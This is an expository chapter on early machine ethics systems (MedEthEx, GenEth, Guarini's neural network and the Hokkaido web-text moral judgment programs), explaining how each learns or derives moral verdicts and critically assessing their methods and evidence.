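MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment recommended by a health worker, who must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. The dilemma involves three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy.

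Each of the two actions gets a score on each duty. For nonmaleficence, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably allow severe harm that the worker could have prevented. Scores of +1 and −1 mean the same for lesser harm, and 0 means no harm is at stake. Beneficence works the same way, with quality of life in place of harm. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. A fully autonomous refusal must rest on adequate understanding and be sufficiently free of outside pressure (such as a lack of money) and inner constraints (such as pain or irrational fear).

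This leaves 18 possible cases: three levels of harm, times three levels of benefit, times two kinds of refusal.

### One case in numbers

In the first training case, a patient has an infection likely to kill him but refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for benefit and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The team judged that the health worker should accept it, because a competent adult has made a fully autonomous decision about his own body.

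The program works with the differences between the two actions, subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. For the antibiotic case, this gives −2 − 2 = −4 for harm, −4 for benefit, and 2 − (−1) = 3 for autonomy. A negative number means that the duty favours the rejected action. Here are all four training cases, with H, B and A standing for the differences in harm, benefit and autonomy:

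| Training case | Better action | H | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lifesaving antibiotic, refused on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2. Relief from some symptoms of a passing virus, refused because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy offering a few more months, refused by a patient convinced he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4. Safe surgery for a disfiguring facial growth, refused out of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

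The program also makes a negative example from each case by swapping the two actions, which reverses every sign. If accepting is right in the antibiotic case, with values (−4, −4, 3), then the program must not choose the alternative, with values (4, 4, −3).

### How the program finds a rule

Inductive logic programming is a machine learning technique that looks for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The programmer labels each example as a true or false instance of some relation, here "this action is ethically preferable to that one". The algorithm then searches for if-then clauses that together cover every true example and no false one. The relation holds for any case that satisfies at least one clause.

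In MedEthEx, every clause sets a minimum for each of the three differences. The third clause is easy to rebuild by hand. Start with minimums of −4 everywhere, which exclude nothing, so the clause covers all eight examples. It has to go on covering case 3, at (2, 2, −2), while losing the four negative examples. Requiring A to be at least −2 removes (4, 4, −3). Requiring H to be at least 1 removes the other three, whose values for H are 0, −2 and 0. The algorithm can leave B alone. The complete rule has four such clauses, and one action is preferable to the other if any of them holds:

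1. A ≥ 3
2. H ≥ −1, B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
3. H ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
4. B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

Anderson and colleagues translated this into the principle that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise the worker should accept the refusal.

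The team claimed that a weighted sum of the duties could not express the relationship, and its own four cases prove this. Let a, b and c be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. Case 1 requires 3c > 4a + 4b, and case 3 requires a + b > c. Together they give 3c > 4c, which is possible only if c is negative. Case 2 then requires b to be lower than c, and case 4 requires 2b to be higher than c. If b is below a negative number, 2b is lower still, so no weights fit all four cases.

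The proof depends on the scale, however. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.75 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 of the program's verdicts. The team chose a scale on which full autonomy scores only one point more than impaired autonomy, but also held that full autonomy outweighs everything else. A weighted sum can't satisfy both conditions, and this failure is due to the scoring as much as to the duties.

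### How much the four cases settle

Four training cases produced a principle that covered the remaining fourteen, which the team counted in the method's favour. But most of those fourteen follow from the training cases with hardly any learning. In the antibiotic case, a fully autonomous refusal outweighs the strongest considerations the scale allows, so it must also outweigh weaker ones, which settles eight of the fourteen. A ninth is like case 2 with even less to gain from treatment, and three more are like case 3 with more harm at stake, more benefit, or both.

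The program had to extrapolate in the remaining two cases. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and the treatment would prevent harm, mild in one case and severe in the other, without improving the patient's quality of life. No training case involves harm alone, since in case 3 the patient also loses some benefit. The program recommends trying again in both cases because the third clause puts no condition on benefit.

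Suppose an ethicist looks at the mild case and disagrees that trying again is preferable. The third clause is then wrong, because it covers the differences for trying again, (2, 0, −2). Only B distinguishes this case from case 3, at (2, 2, −2), so the algorithm has to add the condition B ≥ 1 to the third clause. It also needs a new clause that makes accepting the refusal, at (−2, 0, 2), preferable. The conditions B ≥ −1 and A ≥ −1 are enough for the new clause.

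But the new clause puts no condition on harm, so the program would also recommend accepting the refusal in the severe case, where it had previously recommended trying again. A more cautious algorithm might set a minimum for H as well and return no answer in the severe case, but the team's implementation restricted as few of the differences as possible. The ethicist would have to notice the new mistake and enter another case. The team compared this process to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other.

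Anderson and colleagues also thought their principle supported Ross's view that harms weigh more than lost benefits. The two extrapolated cases matter here because only they would show that a mild harm is enough by itself. The verdicts in this domain came from the published views of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, so on those two cases the principle matched the judgment of the same people who set the examples.

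### Learning new duties from contradictions

GenEth, the successor program, starts without any duties. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two actions and enters cases one at a time, naming the relevant features and how strongly each is present. The program infers a duty to maximise a feature, such as respect for a driver's wishes, if the better action has more of it, and a duty to minimise the feature if the better action has less.

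Anderson and Anderson demonstrated this with a car that can take control from its driver. In their first case, the driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object ahead, and the car should leave the driver alone. Taking control and leaving the driver alone differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, by 2 points. The program begins with a rule that permits everything, raises one minimum, and arrives at a first principle that an action is preferable if its autonomy difference is at least −1.

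The second case contradicts the first principle. The driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take control. Taking control is 2 points better at staying in the lane and 2 points worse for autonomy, so that principle favours the wrong action. The program repairs it by adding to the old clause a requirement that the lane difference be at least −1, and by writing a second clause under which any action at least 1 point better at staying in the lane is preferable.

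A later case, in which a driver speeds towards a hospital, adds two features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. In another, a bale of hay lies on the road and a second car is close behind, so the ethicist has to distinguish severe harm from ordinary harm. The program can also detect when the ethicist has given opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some feature or degree that nobody has recorded, and the ethicist has to find it.

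Detecting conflicts between examples is more useful than silently averaging them, but GenEth detects conflicts only among the cases it has, and six driving cases leave many gaps. The final driving principle has five clauses. Under one, an action is preferable if it is better at staying in the lane, with no other condition, and under another, if it is better at preventing imminent harm. If a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child, and the car could steer back and hit the child, taking control is preferable under the first clause and leaving the driver alone is preferable under the second, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that so few cases could not cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and expected further cases to refine the principle.

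### Five ethicists and 28 questions

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by putting 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists and comparing their answers with the program's. The questions came from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The Andersons called this an Ethical Turing Test, crediting Allen, Varner and Zinser with the inspiration, though it has no interrogator trying to tell human from machine.

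The five ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 of the questions, and a majority did on the other 11. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without her, agreement was 95 of 112, or 85%, and the other four ranged from 75% to 89%. Since every dilemma has two actions to choose from, guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

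About 60% of the questions were also training cases. The program was almost certain to give the answers it had been taught on these, so they in effect tested whether the outside ethicists shared the project's verdicts. Such agreement matters because the method depends on consensus, but it is little evidence that the program generalises well. The 88% figure combines these questions with new ones. For driving, the test included all six training cases and only two new ones, one in which a driver mildly exceeds the speed limit and one in which a driver starts to brake for a bale of hay.

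The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. In 2006, the team said it had started with medicine partly because biomedical ethicists agreed more than ethicists in other fields. In 2014, the Andersons suggested instead that consensus was clearer in the other three domains because those domains are less ethically sensitive. If so, the method is most reliable on the easiest moral questions. The Andersons also held that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

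Anderson and Anderson thought they could raise the score by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. This would probably work, but it would also make the test easier, because ethicists would no longer have to decide what matters in each case, only how the features used by the program trade off.

### What people supply and what the program learns

These programs learn only how to trade off duties against each other. People choose the dilemma and its two possible actions, identify the duties, score each action and provide the verdicts. The Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, lists four steps, beginning with cases on which there is general agreement. The learning algorithm is mainly responsible for the third step, which combines the duties into a principle for cases where they conflict.

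Health workers using MedEthEx answer questions, and an interface built with ethicists' knowledge converts their answers into scores, but the workers must still make the hard judgments. The team treated the religious patient's refusal as fully autonomous because his beliefs were long-standing. A health worker might instead decide that fear of his community was constraining him and lower the score for accepting from +2 to +1. The differences for trying again would then be (4, 4, −2), which satisfy the third clause, so the program would reverse its advice about a man who is likely to die. The four training cases could not help the worker choose between the two scores.

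Because the vocabulary is small, a user can see which clause produced a verdict and which case led to that clause, so the program can support its advice with both a principle and an analogy. The Andersons chose inductive logic programming partly for this reason and partly because statistical methods usually need more examples than ethicists are likely to agree on.

### Guarini's network for killing and allowing to die

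Every clause in MedEthEx is a general principle, but some philosophers doubt that moral judgment needs principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), generalists think that morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this. The best-known particularist, Jonathan Dancy, holds that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. For instance, fun is usually a reason to go on an outing, but not if the outing is to watch someone being humiliated.

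Dancy thinks that moral questions have right answers. His critics asked how anyone could learn those answers without principles. In 1999, Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how, and Guarini set out to test this suggestion.

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by the strength of the connection, adds up the products, and passes on a result. Unlike McLaren's programs, the network is trained. The training algorithm, which is a rule but not a moral one, adjusts the strengths of the connections.

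Guarini used a simple recurrent network, which can process a sequence one item at a time. A later version, which Guarini described in the journal *Topoi* in 2013, had 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and a single output unit. For the story "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", the network first receives a string of numbers that stands for Jill. The hidden units process it, and the network copies their values to the context units, which serve as a working memory. The network then receives the code for "kills", which the hidden units combine with the stored values. This continues to the end of the story. In training, the target output is 1 if the action is permissible and −1 if it is not.

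The stories have two characters, Jack and Jill, and two actions, killing and allowing to die. The later version adds six motives and eight consequences. The network receives no scores for harm or benefit, and nothing in the code for "kills" marks killing as bad. Guarini's method therefore leaves more to learning than the Andersons' does. But people still labelled every training case and chose which motives and consequences a story could mention.

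Guarini tried two ways of training this version. In the first, the network gave a verdict only after the complete story. In the second, it was also trained on verdicts for the incomplete story, so it had to classify "Jill kills Jack" before receiving the motive and then reconsider. The second way was always faster, and it worked for some networks that could not learn at all the first way.

### What the network got right and wrong

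By Wallach's account, Guarini trained the original network on 22 cases and then tested it on another 38. In the training cases, it counts as permissible for Jack to kill Jill when innocent lives are saved, but not when he makes a lot of money. Wallach reported that the network was relatively good at classifying the new cases. The later version had 59 training cases and 267 test cases, still built from the same small stock of phrases. These tests measure whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar phrases, but not how it would classify a case with a motive absent from its training cases.

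The network's errors depended on the make-up of the training set. If Jack and Jill did not appear in exactly matching cases, the network could become biased towards one sex. For example, if most of the permissible killings in the training set were Jill's, using her name would reduce the error, and nothing in the training algorithm would mark the name as morally irrelevant. Guarini usually presented each case twice, once with each character as the killer. Wallach thought it an open question whether larger sets of cases would remove such biases.

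MedEthEx cannot make this mistake because a patient's sex is not one of its inputs. The Andersons excluded everything about the patient except the three duties. Guarini's network had only two irrelevant names in its inputs, so he could balance them by hand. A more realistic description would contain hundreds of irrelevant details, and someone would have to think of each one before balancing it.

### Reconsidering a verdict

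People also revise moral judgments, often by comparing cases. Guarini was interested in revision using contrast cases, which are alike in all but one respect. Suppose someone thinks that Jill may allow Jack to die to save several strangers, but may not kill him for the same purpose. The cases differ only in the action, so the person has to explain why that difference justifies opposite verdicts or change one of them.

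Guarini used a second network to reconsider the classifications made by the first. A separate network makes sense because the first takes in one story and produces one number, so it cannot compare two stories. Finding two similar cases whose verdicts seem inconsistent is easier than deciding whether the difference between them matters and, if it does not, which verdict to give up. Guarini concluded that his simulations made non-trivial classification look possible, but that reclassification was more problematic.

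Wallach reported that the network could not derive a principle or give a rationale for its classifications, and that Guarini considered this ability essential for more developed artificial moral agents. The network stores what it has learned across the strengths of its connections. An observer may be able to describe the pattern as a reason, for example that saving lives shifts the output towards permissible. But no unit or process in the network represents this as a reason, so the network can't state it, compare it with other reasons or reject it.

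### What the network implies for particularism

The experiment partly supports Dancy's view. The network learned to classify new cases reasonably well, although nobody had programmed a moral principle into it. It is therefore at least possible to learn to make some moral distinctions from examples without first being taught a rule.

Guarini did not go so far as to say that the network works without any principles. He distinguished between total and contributory standards. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, every killing is wrong, whatever else is true of it. If it is a contributory standard, killing always counts against an act, but self-defence may outweigh it. In Guarini's version, a feature's weight can vary from case to case, but it always counts in the same direction. He argued that contributory standards describe his trained network's behaviour better than Dancy's view does.

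His evidence came from the network's 24 hidden units. Their values after the network has processed a story define a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini plotted these points for all 326 training and test cases, using a statistical technique that finds the directions in which the points vary most. The direction of greatest variation neatly separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. The network had received no information about which cases resembled each other, so this arrangement was a by-product of learning to classify them.

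He used this space to study an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She imagined someone who wakes up connected to a violinist who will die without the use of that person's kidneys, and compared this with a pregnancy caused by rape. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone for the same purpose as impermissible. The network placed a killing of this kind on the impermissible side, but Guarini argued that by one measure of distance it is closer to the permissible cases. This would explain how a person can be drawn to Thomson's analogy and still reject her conclusion.

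The result depends on which distance measure is used. Guarini acknowledged that many are available, and that ordinary straight-line distance can give odd results when one group of points is more spread out than another. A measure that finds the expected similarity may model how people see the cases, but it does not establish that the similarity is a morally good reason to treat them alike.

In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini raised a related objection to Dancy's particularism. People judge that one case is more like a second than a third, and the strength of an argument from analogy depends on how similar the cases are. Guarini doubted that Dancy's view could explain these degrees of similarity. He took contributory standards, if short and simple enough for a person to survey, to be attempts to put the dimensions of similarity into words.

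Particularists have a good reply, at least to the evidence from the network. A network learns the patterns in its training set. If saving innocent lives counts in favour of an act in every example that mentions it, the network will probably learn that it always does, and an analyst will find a stable contributory standard. Training on incomplete stories may strengthen the effect, because labelling the bare phrase "Jill kills Jack" as "impermissible" comes close to teaching the network that killing counts against an act unless something else outweighs it. To test Dancy's claim fairly, Guarini would have needed examples in which the same feature counts in favour of one act and against another, with labels that particularists accept.

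He drew a moderate conclusion from the first experiments, that particularism may have some legitimate insights but may underestimate the role of certain kinds of principle. The difficulty of reclassification supports this conclusion better than the analysis of the hidden units does, because it does not depend on which patterns the trainer happened to put into the examples. A person who wants to correct a mistaken verdict needs some view of which differences between cases matter, and the first network had no mechanism for identifying them.

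## How the Hokkaido group derived moral verdicts from web text

McLaren, the Andersons and Guarini each worked with at most a few hundred cases, all prepared for the program. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, computer scientists at Hokkaido University, wanted to use accounts that millions of people had already written for other reasons. If people who write about stealing go on to mention anger, shame and arrests, a program can count those words and classify stealing as bad.

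The idea came from the group's work on a chatbot. They tried to calculate the average personality of Japanese internet users so that they wouldn't have to invent one for the chatbot by hand. This "Mr. Internet" would wear jeans and T-shirts if most users did, and would like beer because most Japanese people did. The average personality was much harder to create than they expected, but they thought the same statistics could serve as a "safety valve" for household robots.

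### Imitating millions

In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, Rzepka and Araki (2005) compared ethics with grammar. People learn to speak without studying grammar, and most people behave ethically without studying ethics. Rzepka and Araki had read some Bentham, Mill and Ross, but found it difficult to apply universal rules to a kitchen robot. Asimov's laws sounded logical to them, but a robot must know what "harm" means before it can avoid harming people. They asked whether machines that imitate "millions not few" might be safer than machines that obey rules set by a few people.

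The proposal depends on most people being decent, at least when they write about what they and others do. Rzepka, Komuda and Araki (2009) explicitly presumed in *Bacteria Lingualis in The Knowledge Soup* that most people follow the Golden Rule.

Rzepka and Araki planned to extract two basic quantities from the web. The first, Positiveness, was meant to distinguish good from bad by comparing how often people write that they like or dislike something. They printed this formula, in which each word stands for the number of times it occurs with the thing in question:

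Positiveness = (disliked + 1.3 × hated) / (liked + 1.3 × loved)

The factor of 1.3 gives the stronger words more weight. In an invented example, a search for "beer" finds 80 uses of "disliked", 40 of "hated", 500 of "liked" and 200 of "loved". The ratio is (80 + 52) / (500 + 260), or about 0.17. For "warm beer", the invented counts are 60, 30, 20 and 10, so the ratio is (60 + 39) / (20 + 13), or 3.

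As printed, the formula gives warm beer, which people dislike, a higher Positiveness than beer. Rzepka and Araki clearly intended the opposite, since they used warm beer as an example of a low value. They probably swapped the top and bottom of the fraction. Swapping them back gives about 5.8 for beer and 0.33 for warm beer.

The second quantity, Usualness, was meant to distinguish correct from wrong. The program checks how often a combination of words occurs in web text, focusing particularly on Japanese particles, the short words that mark a noun's role in a sentence. It treats a combination that never occurs as abnormal. Rzepka and Araki knew that this equates what is common with what is correct, and said they would keep the assumption as long as it worked.

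The Good Feeling Pursuit Hypothesis, a rule the group set by hand, connects these measurements to action. The hypothesis is that people do everything in order to feel good. If a user says he is cold, the robot checks whether being cold is a negative state, finds out what people usually do about it, and proposes one of those actions that it can perform. The safety valve was for when the user is out and the robot has to decide alone. Rzepka and Araki planned to simulate a robot in a small flat and send in intruders, and they expected the robot to call the emergency services.

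They also saw the web's bias towards everyday life as a safeguard. They found about 40.9 times more information on what to do after cutting a finger than on what to do when ruling the world, so a program could ignore options that people hardly ever mention.

### Turning an act into search queries

Positiveness measures what people think of a thing, but a moral verdict on an act also requires some idea of its consequences. The 2005 proposal briefly mentioned finding these through the Japanese verb forms that correspond to "if". These forms became the core of the later systems.

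*The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances* (Rzepka, Masui and Araki, 2009) described a first version of the program, which used Google and took an actor, an object and an action as input. It classified the actor, A, as human if the web contained more than 20 examples of "A has lied", as an animal if it contained more than 20 of "to keep A", and otherwise as a thing. The program then collected the phrases that followed the act and searched them for emotional words and for expressions such as "not allowed" and "should".

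*Machine Moral Development* (Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2010) gave the first full account of the method, with a worked example. Radoslaw Komuda belonged to a theology faculty in Poland. The team adapted a program that Wenhan Shi and others had written in Hokkaido to find the emotions people associate with a sentence.

The example begins with the phrase *okane wo nusumu*, "stealing money". The program changes the verb into five forms that Japanese writers use to link an event to what follows from it:

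- *nusumu to*
- *nusumu node*
- *nusumu kara*
- *nusunde*
- *nusundara*

These phrases mean roughly "if", "when", "because" or "after" someone steals money, depending on the form and the sentence. The program sends each phrase to a search engine as an exact-match query, called an if-form query. The engine returns snippets, the short extracts of text around each match.

The verb forms matter because a page that mentions theft may contain emotional words for unrelated reasons. A sentence that begins "if you steal money" is much more likely to describe what happens to thieves or how people feel about them. The grammar therefore provides some of the information that McLaren's encoders supplied when they recorded which event led to which.

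The wording of the act also determines whose experience the program looks for. Komuda and colleagues searched for both "to fire somebody" and "to be fired". The most frequent emotions for "to fire somebody" were fear (7 of 40 matches) and joy (6), while the most frequent for "to be fired" was sadness (6 of 25). They wanted a full assessment to combine the viewpoints of the person acting, the person affected and a spectator, but the program treated each phrase separately.

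### The two lexicons

The program searches the snippets for words from two lexicons, or lists of words sorted into categories. The first comes from Akira Nakamura's *Dictionary of Emotive Expressions* (1993), compiled over decades from Japanese literature. It includes plain words such as *ureshii* (happy), as well as idioms and comparisons such as *itai hodo kanashii* (so sad it hurts). Nakamura sorted the expressions into ten emotions. Komuda and colleagues counted 2,100 entries, while later papers by the group gave 1,677, perhaps because some expressions appear under more than one emotion.

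The list has far more expressions for bad feelings than for good ones. Joy, fondness and relief together have 527 entries, fewer than dislike alone, which has 532. Anger, gloom, fear and shame add another 643. Excitement and surprise, with 398 between them, could be positive or negative. A category with more entries has more chances to match, so a simple count may favour negative emotions, although many entries are too rare to match often.

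Emotions alone could not show whether people praise or blame an act, so the group wrote a second lexicon of social consequences. Rzepka and Araki (2012), in *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment*, explained how they made it. They took most of the words from Japanese thesauri, added common expressions of praise and criticism, and entered many words in several spellings and tenses. The result was five pairs of opposed categories:

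| Pair of consequences | Entries on the positive side | Entries on the negative side |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or a reprimand | 18 | 33 |
| An award or a penalty | 25 | 15 |
| Approval or disapproval by society | 8 | 8 |
| Being within or against the law | 8 | 8 |
| Being forgivable or not | 6 | 5 |

The categories draw on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. Young children first want to avoid punishment, then consider what they can gain. Later, people care about being seen as good by others, then about law and order. At the two highest stages, they reason from a social contract or from universal principles. Penalties, awards, social approval and legality correspond fairly well to the first four stages, but the highest two have no obvious counterpart in the table.

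Kohlberg was interested in why people reach a verdict. Two people at different stages may both condemn a theft, one because thieves go to prison and the other because the owner has a right to the property. The program can count the word "prison", but that does not mean it reasons at one of Kohlberg's stages. Komuda and colleagues acknowledged that the justification of a moral judgment matters more in his theory than the judgment itself. They pointed out that rewards and punishments are unreliable signs of right and wrong, since assassins get paid and accidents hurt innocent people. The group took from Kohlberg a list of consequences that people care about, which is useful for building a lexicon but only a small part of his theory.

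### Good, bad or ambiguous

For "stealing money", the program found nine emotional words in the snippets. Komuda and colleagues listed three for anger, two for sadness and one for fear, and left out the rest. Their ranking directly below swaps the first two counts, giving sadness three and anger two. The appendix matches the first counts, so the ranking is probably a mistake. It also lists penalties and reprimands as the estimated social consequences.

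In 2010, the output was only this list of emotions and consequences, and the reader had to draw the moral conclusion. Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) published a rule for turning the counts into a verdict:

1. If there are fewer than three matches, the program gives no verdict.
2. If the most frequent category has more than half of all matches, that category decides.
3. If it does not, but the two most frequent categories together have more than half, both of them decide.
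4. If two-thirds of the result is positive, the act is good. If two-thirds is negative, the act is bad. Otherwise it is ambiguous.

This rule classifies stealing money as bad on the 2010 counts. Anger has three of the nine matches, which is not enough by itself, but anger and sadness together have five. Both are negative, so the result is negative. The slip in the ranking does not change the result because the same two categories total five matches in either order.

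The verdict on "eating beef" can depend on how a programmer classifies excitement. The 2010 search found 48 emotional words, including 14 for joy, 8 for excitement and 7 for fear. Joy and excitement account for only 22 of these, less than half, so presumably all three categories count toward the verdict. If excitement is a positive emotion, exactly two of the three categories are positive. Eating beef is then good under the rule as Komuda and colleagues worded it in their text, but ambiguous under their flowchart, which requires more than two-thirds. If excitement is a negative emotion, two of the three categories are negative, and eating beef is bad under the wording in the text.

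The two-thirds threshold also served a moral purpose by making the program cautious when people disagreed. In *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*, Rzepka and Araki (2014) wrote that their program adopts the average judgment when more than two-thirds of users agree and avoids the action when opinions are more evenly divided. But the program counts words, and one blogger can write several of them, so two-thirds of the matches may not represent two-thirds of the people.

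### From Yahoo to stored blogs

The 2010 system searched pages indexed by Yahoo Japan. Yahoo allowed 5,000 searches a day, and each act needed five if-form queries with up to 500 snippets each. The group wanted to use the program in conversation, where a user will not wait long for an answer, so they switched to text stored on their own computer, a collection of blog entries that Michal Ptaszynski and others had gathered from the Japanese service Ameba. With a fast disk and 48 gigabytes of memory, searching the collection's 274 million sentences took less than two seconds.

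The blogs were a much smaller source than Yahoo's index, and exact if-form queries found very little in them. Komuda and colleagues tried eleven conditional and causal endings for "stealing something", and none produced more than four hits. The program found consequences for only six of the 69 acts.

They responded by dropping the if-forms. They first searched for the basic form of the verb, then cut it to its stem, so that *taberu* (eat) became *tabe* and matched many more forms. Using stems doubled the number of acts with a result, but also removed the grammatical sign that one thing follows from another. Such a search could match a sentence like "I was so lonely that I ate a hamburger" (an invented example) and count loneliness against eating hamburgers, even though the loneliness came first.

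The group also reduced Nakamura's list to 145 common expressions, because many of the others were old-fashioned and produced irrelevant matches. Rzepka and Araki reported in 2012 that this shortened the average stemmed search from 40.3 seconds to 7.1. The reduction also made the emotion lexicon about the same size as the social one, which had 126 phrases by 2013.

Negation was harder to deal with. A program that only matches words counts "I don't like it" as a sign of liking. Komuda and colleagues tried ignoring every sentence that contained a negation, but this lost too many correct results, so their preferred version did not handle negation.

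Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, went back to if-forms and used 15 of them, including past tenses. They searched the same collection of blogs, which they put at 5.5 billion words, but with a different search engine and much stricter processing of the results. For an act such as "driving a car", the program now did the following:

1. It divided the phrase into a noun, a particle and a verb, and made 15 queries from the verb.
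2. It retrieved up to 100 snippets for each query.
3. It removed very short and very long sentences and those with explanations in brackets, and replaced emoticons with full stops, because Japanese bloggers often end sentences with them.
4. It divided each remaining sentence into meaningful chunks and looked for words from the lexicons.
5. It counted a word only if it came after the verb and its chunk contained no negation, and it counted identical sentences from one blog entry only once.
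6. It compared the total numbers of positive and negative words.

Rzepka and Araki explained the requirement about word order with a sentence about a man who was unhappy for a long time until he married a nice girl. A program that searches the whole sentence would count "unhappy" against the marriage. The 2015 program ignores the word because it comes before the verb. It would still count unhappiness that a writer mentions after a wedding, because Rzepka and Araki wanted to capture the whole range of experiences and see which were more common.

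Rzepka and Araki also tested whether the program should search neighbouring sentences, and chose to include the sentence after the one that mentions the act. The last step no longer ranks categories, which avoids the odd results that can occur when the verdict depends on three categories. Under the old threshold, anything between one-third and two-thirds positive was ambiguous. They tried four alternatives and found that a narrower band, from 40% to 60%, gave slightly better precision.

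These changes partly restored what the 2013 version had lost. The if-forms and the rule on word order make it more likely that a counted word describes a consequence of the act, but they find fewer examples. A judgment took 4.38 seconds on average, which is slow for conversation but much faster than the minutes or hours that Komuda and colleagues had reported for deeper language analysis.

### The plan to use Bentham's calculus

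Counting words gives every consequence equal weight, so a moment of embarrassment and ten years of grief each add one to the negative total. Rzepka and his colleagues wanted to correct this with Bentham's felicific calculus, a procedure for measuring how much pleasure or pain an act will produce.

Bentham listed seven things to consider about a pleasure or pain. The first four are how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it comes. "Fecundity" is the chance that more of the same will follow, and "purity" is the chance that the opposite won't follow. "Extent" is the number of people affected. In their 2009 paper, Rzepka and colleagues planned to estimate all seven from web text and possibly add them up. They began with fecundity and purity.

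In a workshop paper four years later, Rzepka and Araki, in *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus*, described how much of this they had built:

| Bentham's factor | State of the work in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Intensity | 24 words such as "very" add 0.5 to a match, and 6 such as "a bit" subtract 0.5 |
| Duration | A program converts expressions of time into days |
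| Certainty | Words such as "certainly" or "maybe" add or subtract 0.5 |
| Nearness in time | Word lists for "soon" and "later", not yet in use |
| Fecundity and purity | A proposed search for a cause, a state and a change of state |
| Extent | Planned |

The adjustments for intensity and certainty are easy to program but crude. A plain match for sadness counts as 1 and "very sad" as 1.5. If the program adds both adjustments, "maybe a bit sad" counts as 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as no sadness.

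Duration creates a different problem. The program converts "the whole year" into 365.2425 days and "from morning till evening" into 0.4582, but somebody has to decide how many days of mild pain are as bad as one day of severe pain. Neither the blogs nor Bentham's list of factors provides that ratio. Rzepka and Araki had the same difficulty with nearness in time. They had the word lists but could not agree on how the words should affect the score.

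By 2014 the group also had a simple program for counting the people and things in a sentence, as a step towards measuring extent. In 2015 they were still working on applying Bentham's factors to moral judgment, so the calculus was mostly a plan for weighting the results. But their moral judgment program was already in line with Bentham's basic idea, because it compared the good and bad feelings that come after an act.

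The 2013 workshop paper also dealt with motives, which Bentham's calculus leaves out. Rzepka and Araki wrote a third lexicon, with 184 phrases for fourteen instincts from the psychologist William McDougall's classification, such as escape, curiosity and hoarding. The program looked for these phrases only in the text before the mention of the act, where Japanese writers often put the reason for it. The group hoped eventually to distinguish someone who steals a car for fun from someone who steals one to help another person.

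### Web-based casuistry

Rzepka and Araki (2017) presented *What People Say?: Web-Based Casuistry for Artificial Morality Experiments* at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Melbourne in August 2017. The subtitle connects their work with casuistry, a much older method. The term fits because their method starts with stories about particular acts, as casuists do, and gives those stories more authority than a general theory.

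The systems the group had described up to 2015 resemble casuistry less than McLaren's programs do. The Hokkaido programs collected many sentences about the same act and added up the words in them, without comparing stories with each other or identifying any as settled. Truth-Teller, by contrast, compared two cases reason by reason.

The Hokkaido programs handled differences between cases by searching for a more specific phrase. Rzepka and Araki called the details of an act its "micro-context", and gave "kill a germ" and "kill with a hammer" as examples. This works well if people often write about the specific act. But a more specific phrase matches less text, sometimes far less. In 2010, "someone has killed a man" produced 97 emotional words, while "killing 3 people" produced five. A search for "stealing a car to drive a pregnant woman to hospital" might find nothing, though a casuist would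 have no trouble with that case.

### What came from text and what people wrote

Rzepka and Araki wrote in 2012 that their method did not require programming any moral rules. This is true of rules about particular acts. For example, the program contains no line about stealing, and the connection between stealing and anger comes from what people wrote on the web. If those writers began to associate stealing with joy and praise, the verdict would change without a programmer's help.

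But people had to decide that anger counts against an act and praise counts for it. They also chose the verb forms, wrote or edited the lexicons, and set the thresholds. Together these choices amount to a general moral rule that an act is bad if what people report after it is mostly bad. The rule is close to the one in the Andersons' first program, Jeremy, but it uses word counts instead of the user's estimates of pleasure and displeasure.

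The systems are hybrids by Wallach, Franklin and Allen's strict definition, because a theory about consequences determines how they reach a verdict as well as what task they perform. The group did not always claim otherwise. *Eliza fifty years later* (Rzepka and Araki, 2015) proposed an automatic therapist that would draw on thousands of people's experiences, and its subtitle described the therapist as "using bottom-up and top-down approaches".

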